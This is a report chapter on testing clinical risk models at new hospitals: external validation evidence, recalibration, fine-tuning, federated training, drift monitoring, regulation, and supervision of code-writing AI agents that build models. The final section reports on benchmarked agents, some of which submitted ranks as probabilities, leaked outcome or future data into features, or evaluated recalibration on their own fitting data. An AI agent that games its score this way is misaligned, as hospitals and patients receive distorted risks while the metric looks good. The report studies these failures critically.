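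Each test hospital needs its own row in the results table, with the number of patients and outcomes, the AUROC and its confidence interval, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, the calibration slope, and the net benefit at the threshold that doctors there would use. The report should also list any column that was missing or that the team had to define differently.

The calibration slope is easy to leave out, but it can be the most informative measure. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts long intensive care stays after heart bypass surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.774 on MIMIC-IV to 0.645 on 5,972 eICU patients. In both databases, the number of long stays it predicted was within 5% of the actual number. But the calibration slope fell from 0.97 to 0.63 on eICU, where the intercept was −0.34. These values imply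 that patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 63%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 15%.

### How much models lose elsewhere

The broadest evidence comes from Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 572 studies of machine learning models that predict the deterioration of intensive care patients from routine records. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) tested a model at a hospital that did not contribute to its training data. The share rose from 7.1% of studies published in 2018 to 23.9% of those published in 2022.

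On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. The typical loss is probably nearer 0.05 than 0.037, because almost half of the cases lost more than 0.05 and the statistical model used to estimate the average gives little weight to extreme results. Models that predicted death lost about as much as models that predicted other outcomes, although death is much easier to define.

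Moving to another hospital explains only part of this loss. When a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal validation. Choosing the top score partly selects for luck, so that score would probably have fallen a little even on new patients from the same hospital.

The evidence also comes from few places. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC, eICU or both, and 36 used no other data. Both are American databases of a similar kind, so a model's success in transferring between them is weak evidence that it would work at a small hospital in another country. Nearly all the studies reported the AUROC, but the review could not examine calibration. It also left out tests on newly collected patient data, so the share of validated models may be higher than it found.

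Reviews of narrower fields give similar results. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, about a third of the intensive care studies had an external test, in which the AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found external tests in 27 and prospective evidence in three.

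Training on more than one source helps. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained neural networks on each of four databases and tested them on the others. The largest fall in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model that moved from the Dutch database to eICU. They then trained networks on three databases and tested them on the fourth. For predicting death, these pooled networks reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for networks trained and tested on the same database. They usually did about as well as the best network from a single source, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which source will be best. One exception was kidney injury on the Swiss data, where the AUROC was only 0.68. The pooled networks also often overestimated the risks.

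The team also tried five training methods that push a network towards patterns that hold in every source, but these helped much less. One of them, VREx, raised the AUROC for kidney injury on the Swiss data from 0.68 to 0.75 but lowered it on each of the other three databases, in one case from 0.80 to 0.66. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the source where the network does worst, was never significantly worse than ordinary training but was significantly better in only 2 of 12 tests. The study had just four databases, and the methods might do better with more. For now, adding hospitals that resemble the intended one looks like a better use of effort than changing the training method.

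### The Epic sepsis model as a warning

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The company had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled later independent tests covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70.

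That interval describes the average, so a hospital that bought the model could not expect its own result to fall within it. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published external AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of this spread comes from the scoring method, since Kamran and colleagues got very different values at one hospital depending on which predictions they counted.

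University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison between hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. It therefore did worst at specialist hospitals, which treat many such patients and had the most to gain from a warning.

The first version of Epic's model was a penalised logistic regression, so a simple algorithm does not guarantee that a model will perform well at other hospitals. According to Wong and colleagues, one of its weaknesses was that it used antibiotic orders as predictors. Epic replaced it in 2022 with boosted trees, which performed better than the old version at all four sites. But each site had first tuned the new model on its own patients, so the study does not show how well the untuned model would perform at a new hospital.

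Some models perform well at other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke University's health system in the emergency departments of a community system in Ohio. Across 205,005 visits, the AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at each of four sites.

### AutoML models tested elsewhere

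Far fewer studies have taken a model from an automated search to another hospital. Three give enough detail to compare:

| Model | Training data | Outside test | AUROC at home | AUROC outside | Calibration outside | Frozen first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrognosis, breast cancer survival | 395,862 women, British registry | 571,635 women, American registry | 0.835 | 0.815 | No headline figure | Yes |
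| Feeding problems in tuberculosis | 341 patients, one hospital | 219 patients, one hospital | 0.910 | 0.880 | Brier score 0.147 | Almost |
| DataRobot, five heart and vessel conditions | 3,316 recruited patients | 423 patients, one clinic | 0.72 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.81 | Charts, no slope | Not entirely |

The breast cancer model, Adjutorium, has by far the largest test. Its developers trained it on British patients and tested it on American ones, where its AUROC for five-year survival was only 0.020 lower. PREDICT, the main tool doctors were using, had an AUROC of 0.755 in the British data and 0.775 in the American data, so Adjutorium's lead halved from 0.080 to 0.040. PREDICT was also old. Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, note that the version they replaced was based on women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and that outcomes have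 improved substantially since.

The main limitation for hospitals is that the data came from cancer registries, which collect a standard set of facts about every patient. Registry data contain much less information than ward records about which tests staff ordered and what they suspected, so a model has fewer local habits to learn. The result shows that a model found by automated search can work in another country, but not that one built on raw hospital records would.

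The tuberculosis study is closer in size to the invented hospital. *An interpretable AutoML-based prediction model for enteral nutrition intolerance* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicted which severely ill patients would not tolerate tube feeding. The researchers had 426 patients from one Chinese hospital, kept 85 as an internal test set, and used 219 patients from a second hospital as the outside test. The search and the final training used neither test set. The researchers departed from a frozen pipeline only by filling in missing values separately in the outside data, which hardly matters because less than 1% of the values were missing.

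The automated model's AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.880 in external testing. With only 34 cases in the internal test set, the standard error of that difference is about 0.044, so the true change could be anything from a small gain to a loss of more than 0.1. Logistic regression fell from 0.780 to 0.740 and XGBoost from 0.860 to 0.842, so there is no sign that the automated model lost more than the others. The automated model's Brier score rose from 0.131 to 0.147, still much better than the 0.24 from giving every patient the average risk, but the study does not report a calibration slope.

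The test was also easy, because the patients at the second hospital closely resembled the training patients. Feeding problems affected 39.7% of them and 39.9% of the training patients, and the groups did not differ significantly in age, weight, drugs, type of feeding tube or any other recorded characteristic. This similarity is a weakness in an external test, because it leaves the model almost untested on a different mix of patients. Li, Wu and colleagues present it as a strength, since it makes the groups comparable. The study also resembles the papers with oddly named search methods in the previous section, including its list of rival models, and should be read with the same caution.

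*Cardiovascular risk assessment enhanced by automated machine learning in a multi-phase study* (Bibi, Schaffert and colleagues, 2025) used the commercial platform DataRobot to train models on patients who had a heart catheter examination in the Rhine-Neckar region of Germany between 1997 and 2000. The models were then tested on patients seen from 2017 to 2020 at a lipid clinic in Mannheim, in the same region. The two datasets had 36 columns in common. The models detected conditions that patients already had, such as coronary artery disease and stroke, so the task was closer to diagnosis than prediction.

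Bibi and colleagues did not train their models on the clinic's data, but they did use it to select them. They planned to keep only models with an AUROC of at least 0.70 in both datasets, which removes the failures an external test should reveal. Even so, the lowest external AUROC they report is 0.647.

Classification thresholds can work badly at a new site. With the platform's default threshold, the model for coronary artery disease classed 362 of the 423 clinic patients (86%) as having the disease. About half of the clinic patients had it, compared with 78% of the training patients. The model for acute coronary syndrome flagged only 14 patients, although about 28% had the condition. Statin use was the most important input to the coronary artery disease model. Among people sent for a heart examination in the 1990s, statin use probably indicated known heart disease, whereas a lipid clinic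 prescribes statins to many patients because of their cholesterol. This difference may explain many of the false positives, and a model search on one dataset cannot detect differences of this kind.

Other studies add little evidence. *Development of a predictive model using automated machine learning*, on drug-resistant infections, reports an AUROC of 0.925 on its training set and 0.894 on an independent test set. It calls this external validation, but that label is informative only if a paper also states where the test patients were treated. The AutoGluon model in *T2-FLAIR digital subtraction radiomics versus neuroradiologist visual assessment* was tested on properly withheld outside data, but it learned from brain scans instead of health records, and the test had 38 patients. The stomach cancer study from the previous section used a second hospital, but its figures are inconsistent. ATHENA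 has results from two further hospitals, but the system trains a new network at each, so they don't test one model across hospitals.

Other researchers can rarely run the missing tests. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, the review of diabetes models, found that none of the 13 studies it covered had shared their full code or modelling pipeline.

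The direct evidence on AutoML models built from hospital records consists of a few small studies, each with a single outside site. None of the three in the table reports a calibration slope at the new site or compares the model the search selected with the candidates it rejected. A hospital offered such a model should expect its performance to drop at least as much as that of other prediction models, and should test the frozen model on its own patients before any doctor sees a prediction.

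## Adapting the model to a new hospital and updating it

When a frozen model does badly at a new hospital, that hospital can often repair it without building its own. Suppose a neighbour of the invented hospital tests the 24-hour mortality model on 1,000 of its past admissions, of which 100 (10%) ended in death. That is twice the death rate at the hospital that built the model. The neighbour has five options, listed by how much local data they need:

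| Option | What changes | Local data needed | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model as is | Nothing | None to start, about 100 deaths to test it | Any fault the test finds |
| Move the threshold | The displayed risk at which staff act | Enough deaths to measure the share caught | The displayed risks and the ranking |
| Recalibrate | All risks, by one or two numbers | Several hundred admissions | The ranking |
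| Fine-tune | The model's weights, starting from their old values | Dozens to hundreds of deaths | Errors that need new columns |
| Rerun the search | Everything | Thousands of admissions | A shortage of local deaths |

### Moving the threshold

Epic's second sepsis model needed a different threshold at each of its four test sites to catch the same share of cases. For a model that predicts death, the new hospital can use its past admissions to choose its own threshold, for example the predicted risk above which 60% of the deaths fall. If those admissions include 100 deaths, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 30 deaths, the margin is about 18 points.

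Changing the alert threshold changes which patients are flagged but does not correct the displayed risks. If doctors use those risks directly, for example by discussing a 20% risk with a patient's family, the model needs to be recalibrated.

### Correcting the risks for a different death rate

The simplest recalibration uses only the two death rates:

1. The odds of death are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 at the first hospital and 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 at the neighbour.
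2. The ratio of the two is 2.11, and its logarithm is 0.75. The correction adds 0.75 to the log-odds of every prediction.
3. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.11 gives 0.528, which is a risk of 0.528 / 1.528, or about 35%.

If doctors at the neighbouring hospital want to act at a true risk of 10%, they can either correct all the predicted risks or flag every patient whose uncorrected risk is above 5%, and both methods will flag the same patients.

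The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. A patient's odds of death are the hospital's overall odds multiplied by how many times as common that patient's values are among patients who die as among survivors. If this ratio is the same at both hospitals, only the overall odds need changing. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) used the same formula in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* to correct models they had trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome.

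The correction is wrong if more of the neighbouring hospital's patients die because they are older or sicker in ways the model already measures. A predicted risk of 12.5% may then already be accurate, and the correction would raise it to 23%. The correction is also wrong if the neighbour tests lactate in everyone, because having a lactate result is then as common among survivors as among patients who die, so the second factor has changed too.

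Fitting a new intercept to the model's predictions for local patients is safer. If the model already predicts an average risk of 10% there, the fitted shift is about zero, and if it predicts 5%, the shift is large. The neighbour still needs enough deaths for a precise estimate. With 100 deaths among 1,000 admissions, the simple correction changes a predicted 20% to between 30% and 39%, allowing only for uncertainty in the neighbour's death rate. With 10 deaths among 100 admissions, the range is 22% to 50%.

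*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) matches each type of error to a repair. Predicted risks that are all too high or too extreme need a new intercept and slope, and a curved error needs a more flexible recalibration. When patients with the same predicted risk have different true risks, for example 15% for the older ones and 5% for the younger, no adjustment of the output can help, and the model needs retraining or more information.

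Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested how much local data recalibration needs, using a penalised logistic regression and three pretrained tabular models, including TabPFN-3.5. In two of his real datasets, event rates differed greatly between the patients used to build the models and those used to test them. The rate of death or dependency after a stroke fell from 80% to 55%, and the event rate in a sepsis dataset rose from 4.9% to 19%. The simple correction for event rate implies log-odds shifts of −1.2 and +1.5. The models' typical errors were similar, between −1.1 and −1.5 for stroke and between +1.2 and +1.5 for sepsis.

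Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 20–22 percentage points to about 2 in the stroke data, and from 12–14 points to about 3 in the sepsis data. The 500 patients included roughly 275 events in the stroke data and 95 in the sepsis data, but 500 of the neighbour's admissions would include only 50 deaths.

Recalibration can also make a model worse. In Ebrahim's simulations, which drew all patients from the same population, refitting TabPFN-3.5 on 100 patients raised its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points in one scenario. For models built on 3,000 patients with an event rate of 10% or 30%, recalibrating on even 500 local patients usually made results slightly worse. Isotonic regression did worst at both sample sizes. A hospital should therefore recalibrate only if its own test shows a fault.

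### COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared several of the options directly. They trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs at four NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. They then moved each trust's network to the other three. The target was to catch 85% of cases. The results below are averages over the networks that came from elsewhere:

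| Trust | Cases in the test set | AUROC as is | AUROC fine-tuned | AUROC of a local model | Caught as is | Caught with a new threshold | Caught when fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 384 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 91 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 29 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

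Moving the threshold raised the share of cases caught from 71% to 88% in Birmingham, but only from 76% to 80% in Oxford. Fine-tuning caught about as many cases as a new threshold and added at most 0.02 to the AUROC. It used half of each trust's training data, which held about 43 to 591 cases. The Bedfordshire row is nearly uninformative, because one case there changes the share caught by 3.4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report no calibration measure, so the study doesn't show whether the adapted networks gave correct risks.

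Even when the model was used "as is", each trust filled in missing values and scaled its columns using its own patients' medians and spreads, on the assumption that hospitals would not share the original values. This requires a batch of local patients and can hide real differences between trusts. For example, if one trust's patients have worse kidney function on average, local scaling makes them look typical.

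A hospital may not be able to fine-tune a model chosen by AutoML. Yang and colleagues note that tree-based methods such as XGBoost normally need the whole dataset at once, and automated searches often choose boosted trees. If recalibrating such a model were not enough, the hospital would have to retrain it.

### A shared foundation model

Fine-tuning works best when the starting model has learned from far more patients than the new hospital has. Guo and colleagues studied a foundation model, a large network that other teams can adapt to many tasks. Stanford researchers had trained it on the coded records of 2.57 million patients to predict the next event in a record. Guo and colleagues took it to a children's hospital in Toronto and to the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. There they used it to turn each patient's history into a list of numbers, and fitted a logistic regression on those numbers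 for each of eight outcomes, including death in hospital. They compared it with boosted trees trained on all the local data:

| Model | Average AUROC, Toronto | Average AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Local boosted trees | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, trained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the gains in the last row were statistically significant. Both versions of the Stanford model were also better calibrated than the trees. But the trees predicted long stays in Toronto better than the further-trained model (0.866 against 0.839).

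With only 128 training patients, half of them with the outcome, the further-trained model matched the average AUROC of trees trained on all the data. But collecting 64 deaths would take about 1,280 admissions at a hospital with 5% mortality, and about 11,000 at the Toronto hospital, where 0.6% of patients died. Guo and colleagues also tuned these models on full-size validation sets, which a hospital with 128 labelled patients would not have.

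The further training needed no outcome labels, but it took many records. To match a network trained from scratch on all of a hospital's patients, it needed about 10% of the Toronto patients and 40% of the Boston ones, more than 100,000 at each site. The hypothetical hospital could realistically use only the unchanged model. It would first have to convert its records to the same coding standard, and the model would ignore any code outside its vocabulary.

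### Federated training

Hospitals can also build a shared model without pooling their patient records. In federated averaging, a central server sends every hospital the same network. Each hospital trains it on part of its own data and returns the new weights. The server then averages the weights and sends the result out for the next round.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained federated networks on 122,251 intensive care stays from two health systems in the Chicago area and the Boston hospital to predict 12 outcomes after the first 24 hours. The best federated networks had AUROCs 0.010 to 0.019 below those of a network trained on pooled records, and most of the benefit came within five to ten rounds. Performance depended heavily on the averaging rule, and one that adapted the size of each update lowered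 AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17.

Even so, the federated networks did no better than networks that each site trained on all its own data. Pooling the records added only 0.006 to the AUROC of the best networks and 0.002 to that of boosted trees. Federation helped most where data were scarce. Local networks became competitive after roughly 3,000 training stays, so a hospital the size of the hypothetical one might benefit from joining.

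The networks also transferred between sites better than boosted trees, losing 0.025 on average compared with 0.079. But the comparison may favour the networks, because Burkhart and colleagues appear to have refitted the final logistic regression on the receiving site's patients, while the trees had no local refitting.

### One model per hospital, or one for all

These studies support local models at large hospitals. In the NHS study, a model trained on the trust's own patients had the highest AUROC at the three larger trusts, and a single model trained on all four trusts did worse than or about the same as borrowed models. A hospital that trains its own model also doesn't have to agree on codes and units with other hospitals, and the model can use local habits, such as when staff order lactate, as long as those habits last.

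The main objection to local models is that small hospitals have too little data. The invented hospital has too few deaths for a wide search, and so does its neighbour, which has half as many admissions and 100 deaths. Another objection is the number of models. A group of ten hospitals that predicts five outcomes would have 50 local models, each with its own threshold, calibration and documentation. If the group checks each one every quarter with a test that has a 5% false alarm rate, it will investigate about ten false alarms a year.

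As a compromise, small hospitals can share one model and set its intercept and threshold locally. Each site then has to set only one or two numbers, and the group can focus its checks on a single model. A large hospital can still train its own model and switch to it if it clearly outperforms the shared one in a paired comparison on new patients.

### Drift and monitoring

Drift is a change over time in a hospital's patients, treatments or record keeping that makes a model less accurate. For example, a better treatment lowers the death rate among patients at every level of predicted risk, and new laboratory machines or testing rules change the model's inputs.

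Monitoring outcomes is slow in a small hospital. If the hypothetical hospital admits 2,000 patients a year, about eight die in a typical month, and chance alone could produce anything from 3 to 14 deaths. A 50% rise in deaths could go unnoticed for months. Changes in the inputs show up sooner because every admission provides data. Staff normally measure lactate in about 33 of 167 monthly admissions, so a jump to 50 would stand out at once. The hospital would then have reason to investigate the change in lactate testing, although the jump would not prove that the predictions had become worse.

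When staff act on a model's alerts, they also change the outcomes used to monitor it. At a 10% threshold, the model flags 300 patients a year, of whom 60 would die without extra care. If closer observation saves 15 of them, 45 die, and the model seems to overstate the risk by a third. Automatic recalibration would then lower the predicted risks for such patients, and some could fall below the threshold and miss care that would have saved them. The hospital should therefore record what staff did after each alert and compare flagged patients with similar patients who received no extra care.

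### Why a rerun search gives a new model

AutoML makes it easy to rerun the search every few months on the latest records. But the new search may choose a different algorithm, different columns and a different way of filling in missing values. The old test results apply only to the old pipeline, and the old threshold may flag a different share of patients with the new one.

Even a simple refit changes which patients the model ranks highest. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, measured this with the flip rate. A model orders a pair of patients correctly when it gives the one who had the outcome a higher risk than the one who did not. The flip rate is the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the new model orders incorrectly. A new model can flip many pairs and still have the same AUROC as the old one if it corrects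 as many others. With an AUROC of 0.80, the invented hospital's model orders 152,000 pairs correctly, so at a flip rate of 4% the new model would get about 6,100 of them wrong.

Siddappa and colleagues then examined an update that adds a data source, which a rerun automated search will do without being told to if the table has gained columns. Their models predicted, three hours after arrival, whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. At that point, 17% of patients had no laboratory results. Retraining the model on its original inputs gave an AUROC of 0.767, and adding laboratory results raised it to 0.802. After laboratory results were added, the 20% of patients at highest predicted risk included 38.4% of all admitted patients, compared with 35.9% after retraining alone. However, they included only 4.2% of the admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8%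 after retraining alone.

The updated model had correctly learned that untested patients are usually less ill, and its risk estimates for them were better calibrated than before. But sick untested patients lost their places on the list to patients with test results. This also happened with boosted trees and at a second hospital, where the share of these patients caught fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. The loss was smaller for the rarer outcome of intensive care or death.

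Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without results recovered nearly all of the loss, while changing the training method recovered only part of it. With separate thresholds, the list at the first hospital caught 18.7% of the untested patients who were later admitted and 38.1% of all admitted patients. The rate for Black patients without results was still slightly lower than under plain retraining (11.7% against 14.2%), so the hospital has to check groups separately even after setting the new thresholds.

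A hospital should therefore treat each rerun as a candidate for replacing the current model:

1. Keep the current model running and freeze the new one, including its preprocessing.
2. Let both predict for the next several months of admissions, without showing the new model's predictions to staff.
3. Compare their ranking, calibration and net benefit on those patients, and list who would gain or lose an alert, by group and by which tests they had.
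4. Switch only if the new model is better or the old one has a fault that recalibration can't repair, and keep the old version so that staff can return to it.

The comparison needs new patients because the errors a refit corrects no longer show up in the data used for it, as *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* points out. With about 50 deaths in six months, the hypothetical hospital could detect only large differences, which is a reason to rerun the search rarely and to try updating only the intercept first.

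### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition. The agency regulates a model that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules for one that estimates mortality 90 days or a year after a lung transplant to help with planning. It could treat the invented hospital's model either way, depending on the model's inputs and on what staff do with a high score. Makers of regulated devices can ask the FDA to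 approve future updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Updates that follow an approved plan need no new application. An open-ended search would be hard to fit into such a plan, because nobody knows in advance which model it will choose.

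The European Union's medical device rules already cover software that predicts disease or guides treatment. Its AI Act of 2024 adds requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight for AI in devices that an outside body must assess. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the maker specified them in the original one, which resembles the American plans. The act as adopted applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital planning an update should check which date is in force.

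## Supervising agents that write the modelling code

Rerunning an AutoML search can give a hospital a new model, but the software still builds it from options that its developers listed in advance. A code-writing agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises modelling code by itself, has no such list. People supply the data, describe the task and usually name a measure to maximise. The agent makes most of the other decisions:

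| Decision | Fixed AutoML tool | Code-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Uses the table's columns, sometimes with standard summaries | Writes code for any feature it can compute from the records |
| Validation | Follows a built-in scheme, such as five-fold cross-validation | Chooses its own split and writes the code for it |
| Training objective | Uses a score that the user picks from a menu | Can reweight patients, combine models or change the objective |
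| After a poor score | Tries another listed candidate | Can rewrite any part of the program |

A hospital can check once how a fixed tool handles missing values and rely on that afterwards, but an agent writes a new program in every run, so somebody has to check each program.

### How an agent searches

AIDE, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, treats a whole program as one candidate and stores every version in a tree. At the invented hospital, a search would work like this:

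1. The language model receives the task and a short preview of the data, such as the column names and the number of rows. It writes a brief plan and a program that trains a model and prints its validation score.
2. The software runs the program and stores the code with its score. It repeats step 1 until it has several independent drafts.
3. If a program crashes, the language model reads the error message and repairs the code, up to a set number of attempts.
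4. Otherwise, the software usually picks the best-scoring program so far and asks the language model for exactly one change, such as a new feature. The result becomes a branch of the old program.
5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until time runs out and returns the program with the best validation score.

A fixed rule decides which program to work on next, and the language model only writes code. For each change, it sees a summary of earlier attempts and their scores instead of the full history. An invented search might produce this tree:

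| Version | Built from | Change | Validation AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Logistic regression on age and vital signs | 0.74 |
| 2 | Nothing | Random forest on all columns | 0.76 |
| 3 | Nothing | Boosted trees on all columns | Crashed |
| 4 | 3 | Correct a misspelled column name | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4 | Add the change in sodium over the first day | 0.79 |
| 6 | 5 | Give deaths more weight in training | 0.78 |
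| 7 | 5 | Average the ranks from versions 2 and 5 | 0.80 |

AIDE would return version 7, which replaces each patient's predicted risk with their rank, scaled from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest, and averages the ranks from two models. The AUROC rises slightly, but the average "risk" is now 50% in a hospital where 5% of patients die.

The Autoresearch protocol, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, is simpler. It gives the agent one file to edit, one metric and a fixed time limit for each experiment, according to Fortune (2026). The evaluation code is in a separate file that the agent cannot edit, according to a blog post by kobybibas (2026).

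Zhou and colleagues adapted the protocol for medical data in Auto-MD-bench. The agent first builds a simple model that runs from start to finish and writes a valid file of predictions. It then makes one change at a time, runs the script and records the change and the score in a journal. It keeps the change only if the validation score beats the best so far, and otherwise restores the previous version exactly. The agent may not edit the data files, the format checker or its own instructions.

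In this medical version, however, the agent writes its own validation split, so it controls part of the score it is trying to raise. A hospital would do better to follow the original and have a person write the evaluation script, with the prediction time, the split by patient and the objective already fixed.

### Auto-MD-bench: better ranking, worse risks

In early 2024, the AIDE agent with GPT-4 Turbo beat an average of 51% of human entrants across 16 online tabular-data competitions. H2O AutoML, which had ten minutes per competition, beat 35%. Auto-MD-bench, from October 2026, tests newer agents on medical data and measures their predicted risks.

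The benchmark has 15 tasks from 10 clinical datasets. Seven tasks require predictions of survival over time, five require predictions of a yes-or-no event such as death in hospital, and three require hourly predictions of sepsis. Zhou and colleagues tested AIDE, AI Scientist v2 (another tree-search system), OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, and Codex with the Autoresearch protocol. All four used the language model Qwen3.8 Flash and had 12 hours per run. Each agent ran three times on each task, for a total of 45 runs per agent. The agents never saw the test outcomes.

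The comparison models were a small neural network version of the Cox model for survival and boosted trees for everything else, all with fixed, untuned settings. Zhou and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 means an uninformative prediction and 1 a perfect one, which turns an AUROC of 0.75 into 0.5.

| System | Average score | Average ECE | Valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | 0.487 | 0.027 | – |
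| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 | 45 of 45 |
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.075 | 45 of 45 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 | 45 of 45 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.072 | 33 of 45 |

Codex and Autoresearch each beat the baseline on 14 of the 15 tasks, but their average lead of 0.03 is equivalent to only about 0.015 in AUROC. They also used much the same algorithm as the baselines, with boosted trees appearing in 89% of their runs, and they usually averaged several versions.

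AIDE beat the baseline on nine tasks, but some of its runs performed very poorly. On one breast cancer task, its three runs averaged 0.749 with a standard deviation of 0.216, which suggests that one of them did little better than guessing. AI Scientist v2 would have scored 0.467 if its 12 invalid runs had been excluded instead of counted as zero. Those runs were invalid because of badly formatted files or wrong patient or time identifiers.

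The calibration errors of Codex and Autoresearch were about three times those of the baselines. Two habits explain nearly all of the excess error across the four agents:

- In 14% of valid runs, the agent submitted averaged ranks as if they were probabilities. These runs account for 75% of the excess.
- In another 9%, it gave rare outcomes extra weight or resampled the data and didn't correct the risks afterwards. These account for a further 18%.

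The remaining 77% of runs contributed only 7%. A hospital that ran one of these agents once would have had roughly a one in four chance of getting badly distorted risk estimates, and the AUROC would not have revealed the problem. Among runs that handled the rare outcome specially but did not submit ranks, the average ECE was 0.008 when the agent recalibrated and 0.160 when it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the code for this analysis. When the same model repeated the classification, 95% of the answers matched, which is evidence of consistency more than accuracy.

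In the earlier comparison of objectives on diabetes data, three of 11 runs under the AUROC objective submitted ranks, and three left their class weighting or resampling uncorrected. Adding calibration to the objective eliminated both problems and cut the average ECE from 0.172 to 0.016. AIDE improved most, with its ECE falling from 0.440 to 0.022, while Autoresearch already had an ECE of 0.005. This evidence comes from only one dataset, but changing a sentence in the instructions takes almost no effort.

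The new objective did not prevent other mistakes. Two of the 11 runs still had noticeable calibration errors. In one, AIDE fitted and evaluated its recalibration on the same predictions. In the other, AI Scientist v2 built a feature from the outcome column, so the predictions it recalibrated already contained information about the outcome.

Changing the language model behind Codex barely affected its ranking of patients. The average score was 0.517 with both Qwen3.8 Flash and gpt-6-luna, and 0.520 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Calibration varied more, with an average ECE of 0.086 for Qwen3.8 Flash, 0.041 for gpt-6-luna and 0.029 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was close to the baselines' 0.027. If a supplier replaces the model inside an agent, the hospital should repeat its calibration checks even if the AUROC stays the same.

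### Performance at new hospitals

Five of the tasks used test patients from another cohort, hospital or period. This table gives the share of the score that each system kept at new hospitals, compared with a version of the task in which the training data included the test hospitals:

| Task | Simple baselines | AIDE | Codex | Autoresearch | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care patients | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
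| Sepsis | 52% | 41% | 52% | 61% | 63% (one run) |

The simple baseline also lost about half its score on sepsis, so most of the loss probably comes from the task. The mortality models were trained on patients from many hospitals in the eICU database, whereas the sepsis models were trained on data from one hospital system and tested on another. The sepsis score also rewards alarms at the right hour and penalises false ones, so it can fall when the alarm threshold doesn't suit the new patients.

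Zhou and colleagues then added 500 labelled patients from the new hospital to the sepsis training data. Codex's score rose from 0.231 to 0.299, and the baseline's rose from 0.199 to 0.248. Autoresearch's score fell from 0.268 to 0.253, a change smaller than the variation between its runs.

### Errors that a good score can hide

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the agents' sepsis models used later information by cutting off the end of each test patient's record, rerunning the agent's code and comparing the alarms for the remaining hours with the originals. If an alarm at hour 10 changes when hours 20 to 40 are removed, the code used later data to produce it.

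Three of AIDE's nine runs failed the test, and the four runs by other agents passed. The test did not include Codex or Autoresearch, so their failure rates are unknown. The invented hospital can run the same test by deleting everything after hour 24 from copies of its test records and checking that every prediction stays the same.

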